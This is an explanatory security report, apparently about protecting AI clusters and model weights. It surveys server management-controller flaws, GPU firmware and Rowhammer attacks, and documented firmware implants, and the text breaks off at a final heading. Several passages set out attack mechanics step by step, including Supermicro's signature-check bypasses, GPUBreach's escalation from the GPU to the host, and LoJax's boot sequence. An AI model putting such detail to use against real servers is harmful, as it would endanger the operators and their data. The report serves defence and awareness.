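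To install a firmware implant, an attacker usually needs administrator or kernel access and a flaw or misconfiguration that allows writing to the flash chip, though on some servers the attacker can reach the chip through the management controller instead. An attacker with that much access can often steal a model's weights immediately, so an implant is useful mainly to someone who wants to stay for months or return after a clean-up.

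GPU clusters reduce some of these difficulties, because one working implant may fit thousands of identical servers and the attacker can ruin a few test machines first.

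## What can an attacker do from the server's management controller?

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an administrator work on a server over the network as if they were standing in front of it with a keyboard and an installation disc. An attacker who takes over the BMC gets the same access. On some servers, the attacker can also use the BMC to rewrite the motherboard firmware.

### A second computer on the motherboard

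A BMC has its own processor, memory, flash chip, operating system and user accounts (Moore, 2026, *Lights Out*). It runs on standby power, so it starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before any of the server's other firmware runs, and stops only when someone cuts the power.

Security tools on the server don't run on the BMC. They mostly interact with it by sending requests, so when a tool checks the BMC's firmware version, the result comes from the BMC itself. The iLOBleed implant, found on HPE servers in 2021, used this to fake firmware upgrades.

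Some BMCs have their own network port, which operators can connect to a separate management network. Others share a port with the server, and their traffic passes through firewall rules written for the server. Many boards support both, and an administrator can switch between them with one command, so an operator may believe that a BMC is on a separate network when it isn't.

### From the BMC into the server

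Each of the BMC's main functions is useful to an attacker.

| BMC function | What operators use it for | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Power control | Restarting a server that has stopped responding | Keep servers switched off or restarting endlessly |
| Remote keyboard and screen | Changing firmware settings, or logging in when the network is down | Change the boot options to get administrator access, or turn off Secure Boot |
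| Virtual disk | Installing an operating system remotely | Start the server from another system and read its disks |
| Firmware updates | Updating the UEFI firmware | Install a firmware implant, if the signature check is missing or faulty |
| Access to the server's memory, on some models | Exchanging data with the operating system | Read or change the running kernel |

NVIDIA's security researchers tested several of these attacks on BMC firmware from AMI, which NVIDIA and many other server makers use. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. One was a buffer overflow that an attacker could trigger before logging in. It was easy to exploit because the firmware had none of the usual protections against memory corruption. The researchers also found that the BMC stored its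 encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them.

Once in control of the BMC, the researchers used its remote screen to change the server's boot options and got a command line on the main operating system without a password. They could read the server's files because its disk was unencrypted. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but turning it on might not have stopped them, because they also found an interface through which the BMC could write to the server's SPI flash and used it to change the stored settings that control Secure Boot. AMI has since fixed the flaws.

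An attacker could steal model weights from an AI server's disk in much the same way. They would have to restart the server first, which an operator would probably notice during a training run. Disk encryption would also hinder them, unless the server unlocks its disks automatically at start-up.

On some machines, an attacker can read memory through the BMC without a restart. In 2019, researchers used the BMC in an older HPE server to read the server's main memory and recover the encryption keys of NotPetya, which had locked the machine. Moore found this much harder on Supermicro boards, where an attacker has to change protection settings and restart the server before the BMC can reach the server's memory. The processor's restrictions on device access can also block this access.

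### From the server into the BMC

An attacker can also start from the server's operating system and attack the BMC. Most BMCs accept commands from the operating system over an internal connection called KCS, which has no password. Eclypsium's account of the Cloudborne experiment explains that malware on the server can use this kind of connection to send the BMC new firmware. The only remaining obstacle is the BMC's check of the firmware's signature, which some BMCs don't perform.

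Moore reports that OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, gives full administrator rights to any command that arrives this way. Someone with root access to the server can therefore create a BMC account without knowing an existing password. Some older BMC chips are even more exposed because they let the server's administrator read and write all of the BMC's memory unless the firmware turns this off. Manufacturers kept selling affected boards for years after researchers published the problem in January 2019.

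This matters for isolation because the BMC may be connected to a network that the server can't reach. An attacker who escapes from a container and gets root could take over the BMC and then attack other BMCs on the management network.

### MegaRAC: the first BMC flaw in the US catalogue

BMCs usually accept commands through two interfaces, the older IPMI and the newer Redfish, which is based on web requests. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in the Redfish software of AMI's MegaRAC firmware. An attacker can change the headers of a web request so that the BMC treats it as coming from the server itself, skips the login and grants full administrator rights.

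The flaw has the highest possible severity rating, 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025). Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that an attacker could install malware, damage hardware permanently by raising its voltage, or keep servers restarting in a loop that operators can't stop remotely. On a management network with many vulnerable BMCs, the attacker could do this to thousands of servers at once.

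On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

Little is public about the attacks. CISA (2025) cited "evidence of active exploitation" but named no victims or attackers, and its catalogue entry, which GCVE reproduces, lists use by ransomware groups as unknown. The listing is good evidence that someone has broken into BMCs with this flaw, but it doesn't show whether they left implants or whether any of the servers ran AI models.

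Criminals were attacking BMCs before any appeared in the catalogue. Moore's history of such attacks includes a 2017 flaw in HPE's BMCs and the JungleSec ransomware of 2018.

### The August 2026 research

IPMI has a weakness that manufacturers can't fix without breaking the standard. When someone starts to log in, the BMC sends them a value calculated from the account's password before they have proved they know it. An attacker can then try passwords on their own computer until one produces the same value. They can make billions of guesses without causing a failed login or locking the account. They need a valid username, but many BMCs use a standard one.

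Dan Farmer, a security researcher, described this problem publicly in 2013. HD Moore, who helped publicise it then, returned to it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He scanned about 125,000 management devices on the internet, most of them BMCs, and about 130,000 inside company networks, almost all of them BMCs.

| Share of devices | On the internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
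| Gave out a value for guessing the password | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Easy to take over without a password, using flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Easy to take over without a password, including Moore's new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The internet figures are probably too low, because Moore's total includes decoys, which made up about a fifth of those devices. Counts of exposed BMCs also differ a lot. Moore found more than 82,000 on the internet, while the security company Lava had found 36,872 management interfaces a month earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026). The figures for company networks matter more for AI clusters, whose BMCs shouldn't be on the internet. Moore's company, runZero, sells software for finding exposed devices, so it benefits from attention to the problem.

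Moore confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical, in products from 31 manufacturers. Most require a valid login, but he found four ways to get administrator rights without one. Some of the new flaws are in how BMCs handle IPMI sessions. For example, the two sides may agree to sign and encrypt their messages, but whether the BMC checks each message then depends on a marker that the sender controls. An attacker can clear the marker to make the BMC accept an unsigned command. Moore found this mistake in three separate codebases.

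OpenBMC is among the affected systems. NVIDIA, Supermicro, Dell and some of the largest cloud companies build on it, so a flaw in it can affect many kinds of AI server. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* withholds details of individual flaws until manufacturers have had time to fix them.

Many HPE servers came with a random eight-digit factory password, which a single GPU can guess in seconds once the attacker has the value from the BMC. Moore found 694 HPE servers in 84 organisations that still used their factory password, nearly all of them older models.

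Moore's project relied on language models for much of its work, using 38 billion tokens in a month to take apart firmware, search it for flaws and test the results. It also produced 396 write-ups of failed experiments.

Turning off IPMI removes the password problem and most of the session flaws. But Redfish has its own flaws, such as those in MegaRAC, and Moore found Redfish on twice as many internet devices as IPMI.

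### Three attempts to fix Supermicro's signature check

An attacker who gets into a BMC may want to keep access after the operator changes the passwords. The usual way is to install altered firmware, which the BMC's signature check should reject. Supermicro, which makes many of the servers used for AI, needed a year and three rounds of fixes to correct this check.

The original mistake was to let each firmware image specify which of its parts the signature covers. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) explains that the image contains a table listing where each part starts, how long it is and whether it is signed. The BMC reads the table, calculates one hash over all the parts marked as signed, and compares the result with Supermicro's signature.

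Suppose an image contains a genuine kernel for the BMC and some unused space. An attacker copies the genuine kernel into the unused space, changes the table to point to the copy, and puts a malicious kernel in the original location. The hash still covers the genuine kernel, so the signature matches, but the BMC starts the malicious kernel because it still loads from the original location. The original table is signed too, but the attacker can move it in the same way and put their own table earlier in the image, where the BMC finds it first.

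Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA reported this flaw, CVE-2024-10237. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes how Binarly then got past one fix after another.

| Flaw | Fix released | What the fix did | How Binarly got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | Allowed parts only in approved places | Used a new table with one entry covering all the genuine parts, then replaced the bootloader |
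| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Required the table to be in its normal place, but dropped the earlier checks | Listed that place as belonging to an unsigned part |
| CVE-2025-6198, a similar flaw on other boards | September 2025 | Required the table to list itself as a signed part | Listed only a tiny piece of it, with the rest of the original moved elsewhere |
| CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | Made sure the signature covers the same table that the BMC reads | No known way |

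The first two rounds of patches blocked the particular images that Binarly had built, but the attacker could still choose what the signature covered until the last round. Some Supermicro boards never had the flaw because their BMC firmware uses a fixed list of signed parts.

Newer boards also have a hardware root of trust for the BMC, but on the board Binarly tested, it checked only the bootloader, so Binarly's altered kernel ran whether the feature was on or off.

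Ivanov considers the flaws fixed, with two reservations. Supermicro still signs new firmware with the same keys as the vulnerable versions, although other checks now stop an attacker from reinstalling those versions. On one type of board, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that handled the old one, so an attacker with root access to the BMC might be able to switch the check off. In July 2026, Supermicro fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-3821, that let a logged-in attacker run code on the BMC, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026). It isn't clear whether that flaw would have given an attacker enough access to switch off the check.

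An attacker may be able to keep root access to a BMC without altering its firmware. Moore found that an administrator of one manufacturer's BMCs could restore an unsigned backup of the settings and use it to plant a file that runs as root every time the BMC starts. This worked on about four generations of BMC, and a reset didn't remove the file.

Supermicro lists more than 100 boards affected by the last two flaws and knows of no malicious use. It rates the flaws' severity at 7.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights. That requirement is an obstacle on a company's own servers, but every customer of a bare-metal cloud may already have those rights.

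### Cloudborne: from one customer to the next

Eclypsium tested whether a change to a BMC could remain when a bare-metal cloud server moved from one customer to the next. It rented a server from SoftLayer, part of IBM's cloud, and recorded the serial number. It then changed a single bit in the BMC firmware, inside a comment in a text file, so that the change would be harmless but easy to recognise. It also added a BMC user with administrator rights. It needed no exploit, because the board accepted the altered firmware as an ordinary update.

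They returned the server, which IBM then prepared for its next customer. They rented more servers through a different account until they got the same one back.

| What Eclypsium checked | After IBM had prepared the server for its next customer |
|---|---|
| Extra BMC user | Gone |
| Altered BMC firmware | Still there |
| BMC's root password | Unchanged |
| BMC's logs | Still there |

IBM's process had clearly cleaned up the BMC's accounts but hadn't rewritten its firmware. A new customer could also learn something from the old logs about what the previous customer had done. Eclypsium chose SoftLayer partly because it knew the Supermicro servers there were vulnerable, and it argued that other providers had the same problem.

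IBM was slow to respond. Eclypsium first reported the problem in September 2018 and sent several reminders. IBM published a notice on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium released its findings. In the notice, reproduced in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), IBM accepted that an attacker could overwrite the BMC's firmware, return the server and attack its next user. IBM said it was now rewriting the firmware between customers.

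IBM rated the flaw low severity, noting that a BMC has little processing power or memory. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10, because a BMC can reach the server's files, memory and firmware and send data out over the network. Eclypsium's argument is stronger, since an attacker can use a weak processor to take over a powerful one. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to a server on the morning of 26 February, so IBM may not have cleaned every machine by then.

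Current Supermicro boards check signatures, so they would reject such a crude change. But until January 2026, a customer with administrator rights on an affected board could have bypassed the check. A provider that hasn't installed the final fix is still exposed unless it blocks customers from reaching the BMC. Moore reports that bare-metal providers turn off the KCS connection for this reason.

Eclypsium had to get the same server back to demonstrate the attack, so it picked a data centre with few machines of that type. A real attacker wouldn't need the server back, because an implant could contact them once the next customer had started using it. The attacker couldn't choose that customer, though, and renting many GPU servers to improve the odds would be expensive. The method suits an attacker who would accept any AI company's data, or who knows that a particular developer rents most of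 one provider's machines.

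## Can GPUs and other devices carry an implant?

Like the BMC, GPUs, network cards and drives run their own firmware, so an attacker might be able to hide an implant in one of them and use it to read the host's memory. Spies have used implants in disk firmware. Researchers have run malicious firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs, which mostly go into phones and small devices, but there seems to be no public case of an implant in a data-centre GPU. The most serious attacks on NVIDIA cards so far corrupt the GPU's memory without touching its firmware, and some give the attacker control of the whole machine.

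### Where devices keep their firmware

| Device | Processors inside it | Where the firmware is | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA data-centre GPU | Several controllers, including the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | Permanent code in the chip, a flash chip, and the driver files on the host's disk | NVIDIA |
| Network card | A network controller with small processor cores | Usually a flash chip on the card | The card's manufacturer, if the card checks signatures |
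| Data processing unit (DPU) | Arm cores that run their own Linux, plus a network controller | Flash and storage on the card | The manufacturer signs the firmware, but the operator can choose the operating system |
| Solid-state drive | A controller that manages the drive's flash | Usually a reserved part of that flash | The drive's manufacturer, if the drive checks signatures |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the firmware checks on the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The first of the GPU's controllers to start is the FSP, and permanent code inside it checks its firmware. Some boards also have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that checks this firmware first. An attacker who rewrote the GPU's flash would therefore need either NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in these checks. Supermicro's BMCs, whose firmware was also signed, had such a flaw. NVIDIA publishes little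 about the GPU's controllers, so outsiders can't easily judge how good the checks are.

The GSP's firmware is a poor place for an implant because it is stored with the driver on the host's disk. Even if the GPU accepted an altered copy, wiping the disk would remove it.

A DPU is more promising for an attacker. It has its own operating system, so fairly ordinary Linux malware might stay there while the operator reinstalls the host. DPUs also need security updates. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists fixes that NVIDIA released on 28 July for its BlueField DPUs and ConnectX network cards.

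### What a device can reach in memory

Devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory without involving the processor. A network card, for example, puts incoming messages straight into memory. If nothing limits which addresses the card can access, a compromised one could also read users' prompts or change the running kernel.

The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. The operating system gives it a map of the memory each device may use, and it blocks requests for anything else. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a compromised GPU can reach all of the host's memory if the IOMMU is off, but only the areas its driver has set aside for it if the IOMMU is on.

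Many machines don't have the IOMMU turned on. It is off by default in BIOS settings, according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The default may differ between models, so operators of GPU servers should check the setting.

Even a working IOMMU has to let devices write to some memory, which software on the host then reads. Lin and colleagues cite Thunderclap, an earlier project where a custom-built device exploited operating system flaws to take over computers while the IOMMU was on. They also cite Thunderspy, in which attackers with physical access rewrote the firmware of the controller for Thunderbolt, a fast external port. The altered firmware skipped security checks and allowed a DMA attack. Of these examples, Thunderspy is the closest to a device implant.

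#### Protection that was announced but not switched on

The operating system sets up the IOMMU only once it is running, so the motherboard firmware has to protect memory before then. In December 2025, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* described boards whose firmware reported that DMA protection was active but had not set up the IOMMU correctly. A malicious card in one of these boards could read or change memory before the operating system loaded, and so alter the kernel as it started.

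Two researchers at the video-game company Riot Games found the flaw, according to The Hacker News. It affects boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. Most are for desktops and workstations, but the list includes ASRock's server brand, ASRock Rack. SecurityWeek reports that Supermicro, AMI, Insyde, Phoenix, Intel and AMD products are not affected, and that more than a dozen other vendors hadn't said whether theirs are. The four manufacturers have released updates. On ASUS boards, the owner also has to change a setting to "Enable with Full Protection", according to CERT/CC.

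The attack CERT/CC describes requires someone to plug in a malicious card, which is difficult in a guarded data centre. An attacker who had already put an implant in an installed network card might not need physical access. The card could attack memory at every restart, before any security tool was running. Researchers have so far shown the implant and the memory attack only separately, but the possibility of combining them is a good reason to install the update on servers too.

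### Malicious firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of malicious firmware inside a GPU. A Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules its work. The kernel loads the microcontroller's firmware when the GPU starts, and the GPU doesn't check the firmware.

That breaks several trusted execution environments that researchers designed for these GPUs. The designs assume the kernel is hostile, so they encrypt data while it passes through the kernel's driver, then decrypt it in memory the kernel can't read. The researchers left the microcontroller out of their security analysis because it seemed to do only scheduling.

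Lu and colleagues first used altered firmware to write a test value to ordinary memory, which showed that nothing had verified the firmware. They then used it to write the value to protected memory, and nothing blocked the write. In the full attack, the firmware waits until the trusted environment has decrypted the data and then reads it. Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that the firmware can steal data at more than 40 megabytes per second and can also change a model's answers.

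One defence would be to add the firmware to the trusted computing base, but Lu and colleagues count about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with 5,000 for a typical trusted environment of this kind. The firmware is also closed-source, and it passes from Arm through other companies before it reaches users. Some of those companies post it on GitHub, where an attacker could offer a fake copy.

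#### FAARM's proposed check

FAARM checks the firmware in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor verifies the vendor's signature, compares the firmware's version with the last one it accepted, loads the firmware and locks the memory that holds it. Without the lock, a hostile kernel could replace the firmware just after the check.

Hasan reports that FAARM blocked every attempt to load altered or outdated firmware, and that the whole procedure took about 1.6 milliseconds. But he tested only the logic, in software on Google Colab, an online programming service, with the version number in an ordinary file. His tests don't show whether a real Mali chip can enforce the lock. The version rule is also flawed as written, because it accepts only firmware newer than the last accepted version and would therefore refuse the current firmware the second time the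 GPU started.

#### Why NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are different

The Mali attack works because the GPU accepts whatever firmware the kernel supplies. The H100 should reject any firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. It covers a whole virtual machine rather than a thin layer around a hostile driver.

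For NVIDIA, the evidence doesn't support Hasan's claim that the weakness affects cloud accelerators as well as phones, because Lu and colleagues attacked Mali chips and only described the controllers in NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. They add that AMD doesn't allow modified firmware on its scheduling controller. The warning about small controllers still applies to NVIDIA. A flaw in the GSP or SEC2 could be very damaging, because both handle sensitive data inside the protected area.

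### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory very rapidly, charge leaks from nearby rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker can do this by running a program on the GPU, without administrator rights. Newer memory is designed to protect the neighbours of busy rows, so attackers also access decoy rows to overload that protection.

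All of the cards in the second column below are NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Cards tested without flips | Error correction | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | RTX A6000 | A100, laptop RTX 3080 | Off | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge, 2026 | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | | Off | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
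| GPUBreach, 2026 | RTX A6000 | | Off | Control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor, 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and others | Off on all four, also on for the A6000 | Control of the host, with error correction on |

*GPUHammer* (2025) produced only eight bit flips in four banks of the A6000's memory, after about 30 hours of testing per bank. But flipping the right bit in one weight cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. The attacker must share the GPU with the victim and get the victim's weights stored where a bit can be flipped.

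#### From the GPU to the host

GPUBreach uses the flips for something more powerful. It goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker's program flips a bit in the GPU's page tables, the maps that limit which memory each program can use.
2. The program can then edit its own map, so it can read and write all of the GPU's memory. On a shared GPU, Lin and colleagues used this to copy cryptographic keys and a language model's weights.
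3. The program makes the GPU write a false length into a message that NVIDIA's driver expects from the GSP.
4. The driver trusts the length, copies too much data and overwrites part of the kernel's memory. The attacker ends up with root access to the host.

The IOMMU doesn't stop this because the driver has given the GPU permission to write to that message area. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. The flaw in step 4 doesn't depend on the GPU model. The researchers confirmed it on a laptop card and on an L4, a data-centre card, by simulating the bit flips, which they couldn't produce on those cards.

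If an attacker managed to install malicious GPU firmware, it might be able to send the driver the same false messages that GPUBreach uses. NVIDIA could prevent this by making the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, as the researchers recommend.

#### What error correction changes

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with the data. On these cards it corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but it can mistake three flips for a different error. The early attacks produced so few flips that ECC stopped them. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues saw two cloud providers offering vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

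In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to access the target rows much more often than the decoys. They got about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, so some flips landed close enough together to defeat ECC.

With ECC on, the attack caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks of the A6000. A double error should stop every program on the GPU, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds first, which is long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU is off. The triple error was worse because ECC "corrected" it to another wrong value and nothing crashed. The attack used that error to get root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

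ECC still slows the whole attack on the A6000 from about a minute to about four days. Nearly all of that time goes to finding suitable bit flips, and the attack itself then takes less than two minutes. An operator watching the error counters should notice four days of corrected errors, although the counters become unreliable after a few thousand errors. An attacker who only wants to cause damage has an easier job, since GPUThor can crash the card about once an hour.

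In 2025, NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence. It published a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. As summarised by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. NVIDIA says in the notice that a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Block" is too strong after GPUBreach and the triple error, though "limit" is fair.

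#### Are the GPUs in AI clusters vulnerable?

The largest AI models mostly run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different design from GDDR6. Tests on two HBM cards, the A100 and the A30, found no bit flips. This is encouraging but limited, because GPUHammer tested only four banks of the A100 and GPUThor only one gigabyte of the A30. None of the tests included an H100 or a Blackwell data-centre GPU such as the B300.

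Among newer GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell cards that support ECC inside the memory chips turn this protection on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The GPUThor researchers expect that several flips at once could still get past it, as they have on ordinary server memory. Rowhammer is a demonstrated danger to workstation cards, but it is still unclear whether it threatens the main data-centre models.

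### Would the attacker still be there after a restart?

A Rowhammer attack leaves no code in the GPU's firmware. Resetting the GPU clears its memory, so the attacker has to run the program again. GPUThor can leave a lasting weakness, though. The A6000 replaces faulty rows with spares, but after about 18 hours of attack, one bank had no spares left. The researchers could then trigger the same errors even after restarting the machine. This makes the next attack easier, but it doesn't hide any malware on the card.

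The Mali attack doesn't leave an implant in the GPU either, because the malicious firmware is a file on the host's disk that the kernel loads at each start. An operator can remove it by replacing the disk's contents.

Attackers who get root on the host could try to install an implant in the BMC or the motherboard firmware. NVIDIA's signature checks make the GPU's own flash a harder target, but some of the data stored on a card is easier to change. GPUThor used a public tool to rewrite the A6000's InfoROM, which holds configuration and error records, so that the card wouldn't retire the memory rows being tested. This did not change the GPU's firmware.

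None of these papers describes an implant that stays in the firmware of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, even in a laboratory. Hu, Tang and colleagues mention Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones rather than servers, as a real case that exploited GPU flaws. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, knew of no real Rowhammer attacks in the spring of 2026.

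The lack of known GPU implants is only moderate evidence that they are rare. Few people outside NVIDIA can examine the firmware, and a security tool on the host can't monitor most of what the GPU's controllers are doing. The signature checks probably keep out most attackers. A state that had stolen a signing key or found a flaw in the boot code could get past them, and its implant might go unnoticed for a long time.

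## Which firmware implants have been found in real attacks?

Researchers have publicly documented only about half a dozen firmware implants in real attacks on computers and servers. Most were on the motherboards of Windows PCs, and one infected servers through their management controllers. No public report describes a firmware implant in an AI cluster. The count excludes the BlackLotus bootkit because it is stored on the disk, not in firmware.

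### Two discoveries in 2015

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes two modules that could rewrite the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard drive. The Russian security company recovered them while investigating a spying operation it named the Equation Group. An altered drive could send the computer malicious code in place of what was stored on the disk, so formatting the disk didn't remove the malware. The drive could also keep a hidden area for stolen data.

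The modules were add-ons to the group's ordinary Windows malware, so the attackers already controlled a machine before they modified its drive's firmware. The group had targets in more than 30 countries, including governments, telecoms companies and nuclear researchers, but Kaspersky found the disk module on very few of its targets' machines. The owner of an infected drive can't reliably check or replace the firmware, because the firmware itself carries out both operations, so it is easier to buy a new drive.

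Within weeks, the Chinese security company Antiy finished a second analysis of the components, *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* (2015). The US National Security Agency (NSA) probably developed them. EFF, a US digital rights group, points to techniques shared with the Stuxnet malware and to a former NSA employee who told Reuters that the agency had developed the tools. An NSA catalogue leaked in 2013 also lists a disk firmware implant called IRATEMONK.

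In July 2015, someone published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. Trend Micro researchers found a UEFI implant in the files. At every restart, the implant checked whether the company's spying program was still on the Windows disk and reinstalled it if it was missing, according to CIO's *Hacking Team's malware uses UEFI rootkit to survive OS reinstalls*.

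According to a presentation in the leak, installing the implant required physical access to the computer, but Help Net Security's *Hacking Team spyware survives on target systems with help of UEFI BIOS* reports that Trend Micro couldn't rule out a remote method. Nobody has published a case of a Hacking Team customer using the implant on a victim, but other attackers later reused its code.

### LoJax

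LoJax is usually called the first UEFI implant found in a real attack. It imitates LoJack, a genuine anti-theft program for laptops. Older versions of LoJack had a firmware module that put a small program back into Windows if a thief wiped the disk. That program contacted the manufacturer's server but didn't check whether the server was genuine, and anyone with enough rights on the computer could change the server's address.

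In May 2018, the security company Arbor Networks described copies of LoJack that contacted a server not run by the program's maker. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) reports that these copies differed from a genuine 2008 version by only a few dozen bytes. Many antivirus products trusted LoJack, so they were less likely to flag the altered copies. ESET found the copies mostly at government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

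ESET's researchers wondered whether the attackers had also copied LoJack's firmware module, and then found three tools. The first recorded details of the computer's firmware, the second copied the contents of the flash chip to a file, and the third added a malicious driver to that copy and wrote it back to the chip. The tools accessed the hardware through a signed driver from a free diagnostic program. The third tool worked only if the flash chip's write protection was old or badly configured.

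The tools showed what the attackers intended, but not that they had succeeded. ESET searched the results from its new firmware scanner and found at least one computer with the malicious driver in its flash. On such a machine, each start went like this:

1. UEFI loaded the malicious driver along with the genuine ones.
2. Just before UEFI chose a boot device, the driver loaded code for writing to Windows disks. ESET found strong evidence that this code came from the Hacking Team leak.
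3. The driver put two programs on the disk and changed one letter in a Windows setting, so that Windows ran one of them instead of its usual disk check.
4. That program set up the altered LoJack program to start with Windows, then restored the setting.
5. The altered program contacted the attackers' server, from which it could download more malware.

ESET never saw the altered LoJack program download anything. On a couple of machines, it was the only malware from the group that ESET found, so the attackers may have kept it as a way back in if they lost their other access. Secure Boot wouldn't have stopped the implant, but ESET believes that a properly configured Intel Boot Guard would have kept the infected machine from starting.

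ESET attributes LoJax with high confidence to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear or APT28. Most of the targeted machines had traces of other Sednit malware, and some of the servers had been used in earlier Sednit attacks. ESET doesn't link Sednit to a country, but the US Department of Justice has charged Russian military intelligence officers over hacking attributed to the group.

The firmware tools probably arrived through XAgent, the group's main backdoor. ESET found the tools for copying and writing firmware on the same computer but from different times, so the attackers probably took a copy of the firmware away, tested their changes and came back to install them.

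### MosaicRegressor and TrickBot

The next UEFI implant reused more of Hacking Team's code. Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* describes four malicious components that the company found with its firmware scanner in 2019 and disclosed in October 2020. They put a program named IntelUpdate.exe in the Windows startup folder and replaced it if anyone deleted it. The program belonged to a larger spying framework, one part of which collected the victim's recent documents.

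Several dozen diplomatic bodies and non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe received parts of the framework between 2017 and 2019. All had some connection to North Korea. Only two also had the firmware implant. Kaspersky thinks the attackers spoke Chinese and links them with low confidence to groups that use a backdoor called Winnti. It could not determine how they changed the firmware. Hacking Team's instructions involved starting the target machine from a USB stick, which would require physical access, but the attackers may instead have exploited a flaw in the firmware's update process.

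Criminals were taking an interest in firmware by December 2020, when Eclypsium and another security company, Advanced Intelligence, described a new module in TrickBot, malware that ransomware gangs often used to get into companies. The module used the same signed driver as LoJax to check whether a computer's flash chip was write-protected. It also contained code to write to or erase the chip, but the researchers saw it only perform the check. This is evidence that criminals were preparing to attack firmware, but it doesn't show that they had installed an implant.

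### iLOBleed

Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO, is HPE's name for the BMC in its servers. In December 2021, the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported malware in iLO firmware, disguised as one of the firmware's own modules. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020.

To avoid being removed, the malware faked the update when an administrator tried to update the iLO firmware, and then displayed the new version number. The fake was imperfect because the malware still showed iLO's old design, which HPE had changed considerably.

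The attackers used their position to erase the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system would later lose it again.

Amnpardaz thought using such expensive malware to wipe disks was a blatant mistake, because wiping attracts attention. But it also said the attackers wanted to hide their tracks. They may have been spying on these organisations for months and wiped the disks only at the end, which would also have erased much of the evidence.

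Nobody has identified the attackers. Amnpardaz argued that the cost of the attack pointed to an advanced group. SecurityWeek adds that the United States and Israel are suspected of earlier cyberattacks on Iran. That is a reason to consider them, but it is not evidence that either was behind this attack. Amnpardaz disclosed nothing else about the victims, so it is unclear how many servers had the implant or what those servers were used for.

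The Hacker News (2021) reports that it is also unknown how the attackers got in. They could have attacked iLO over the network or reached it from the server's operating system. HPE (2022) links the malware to a flaw it fixed in 2017 and says only iLO 4 is affected.

An old fix helps only if operators install it. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* counted 7,799 iLO controllers on the public internet, 5,126 of them iLO 4, and found that owners rarely updated them. iLO 4 is still common, making up more than half of the roughly 14,600 HPE controllers from which Moore captured values for guessing the administrator password in 2026.

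### MoonBounce and CosmicStrand

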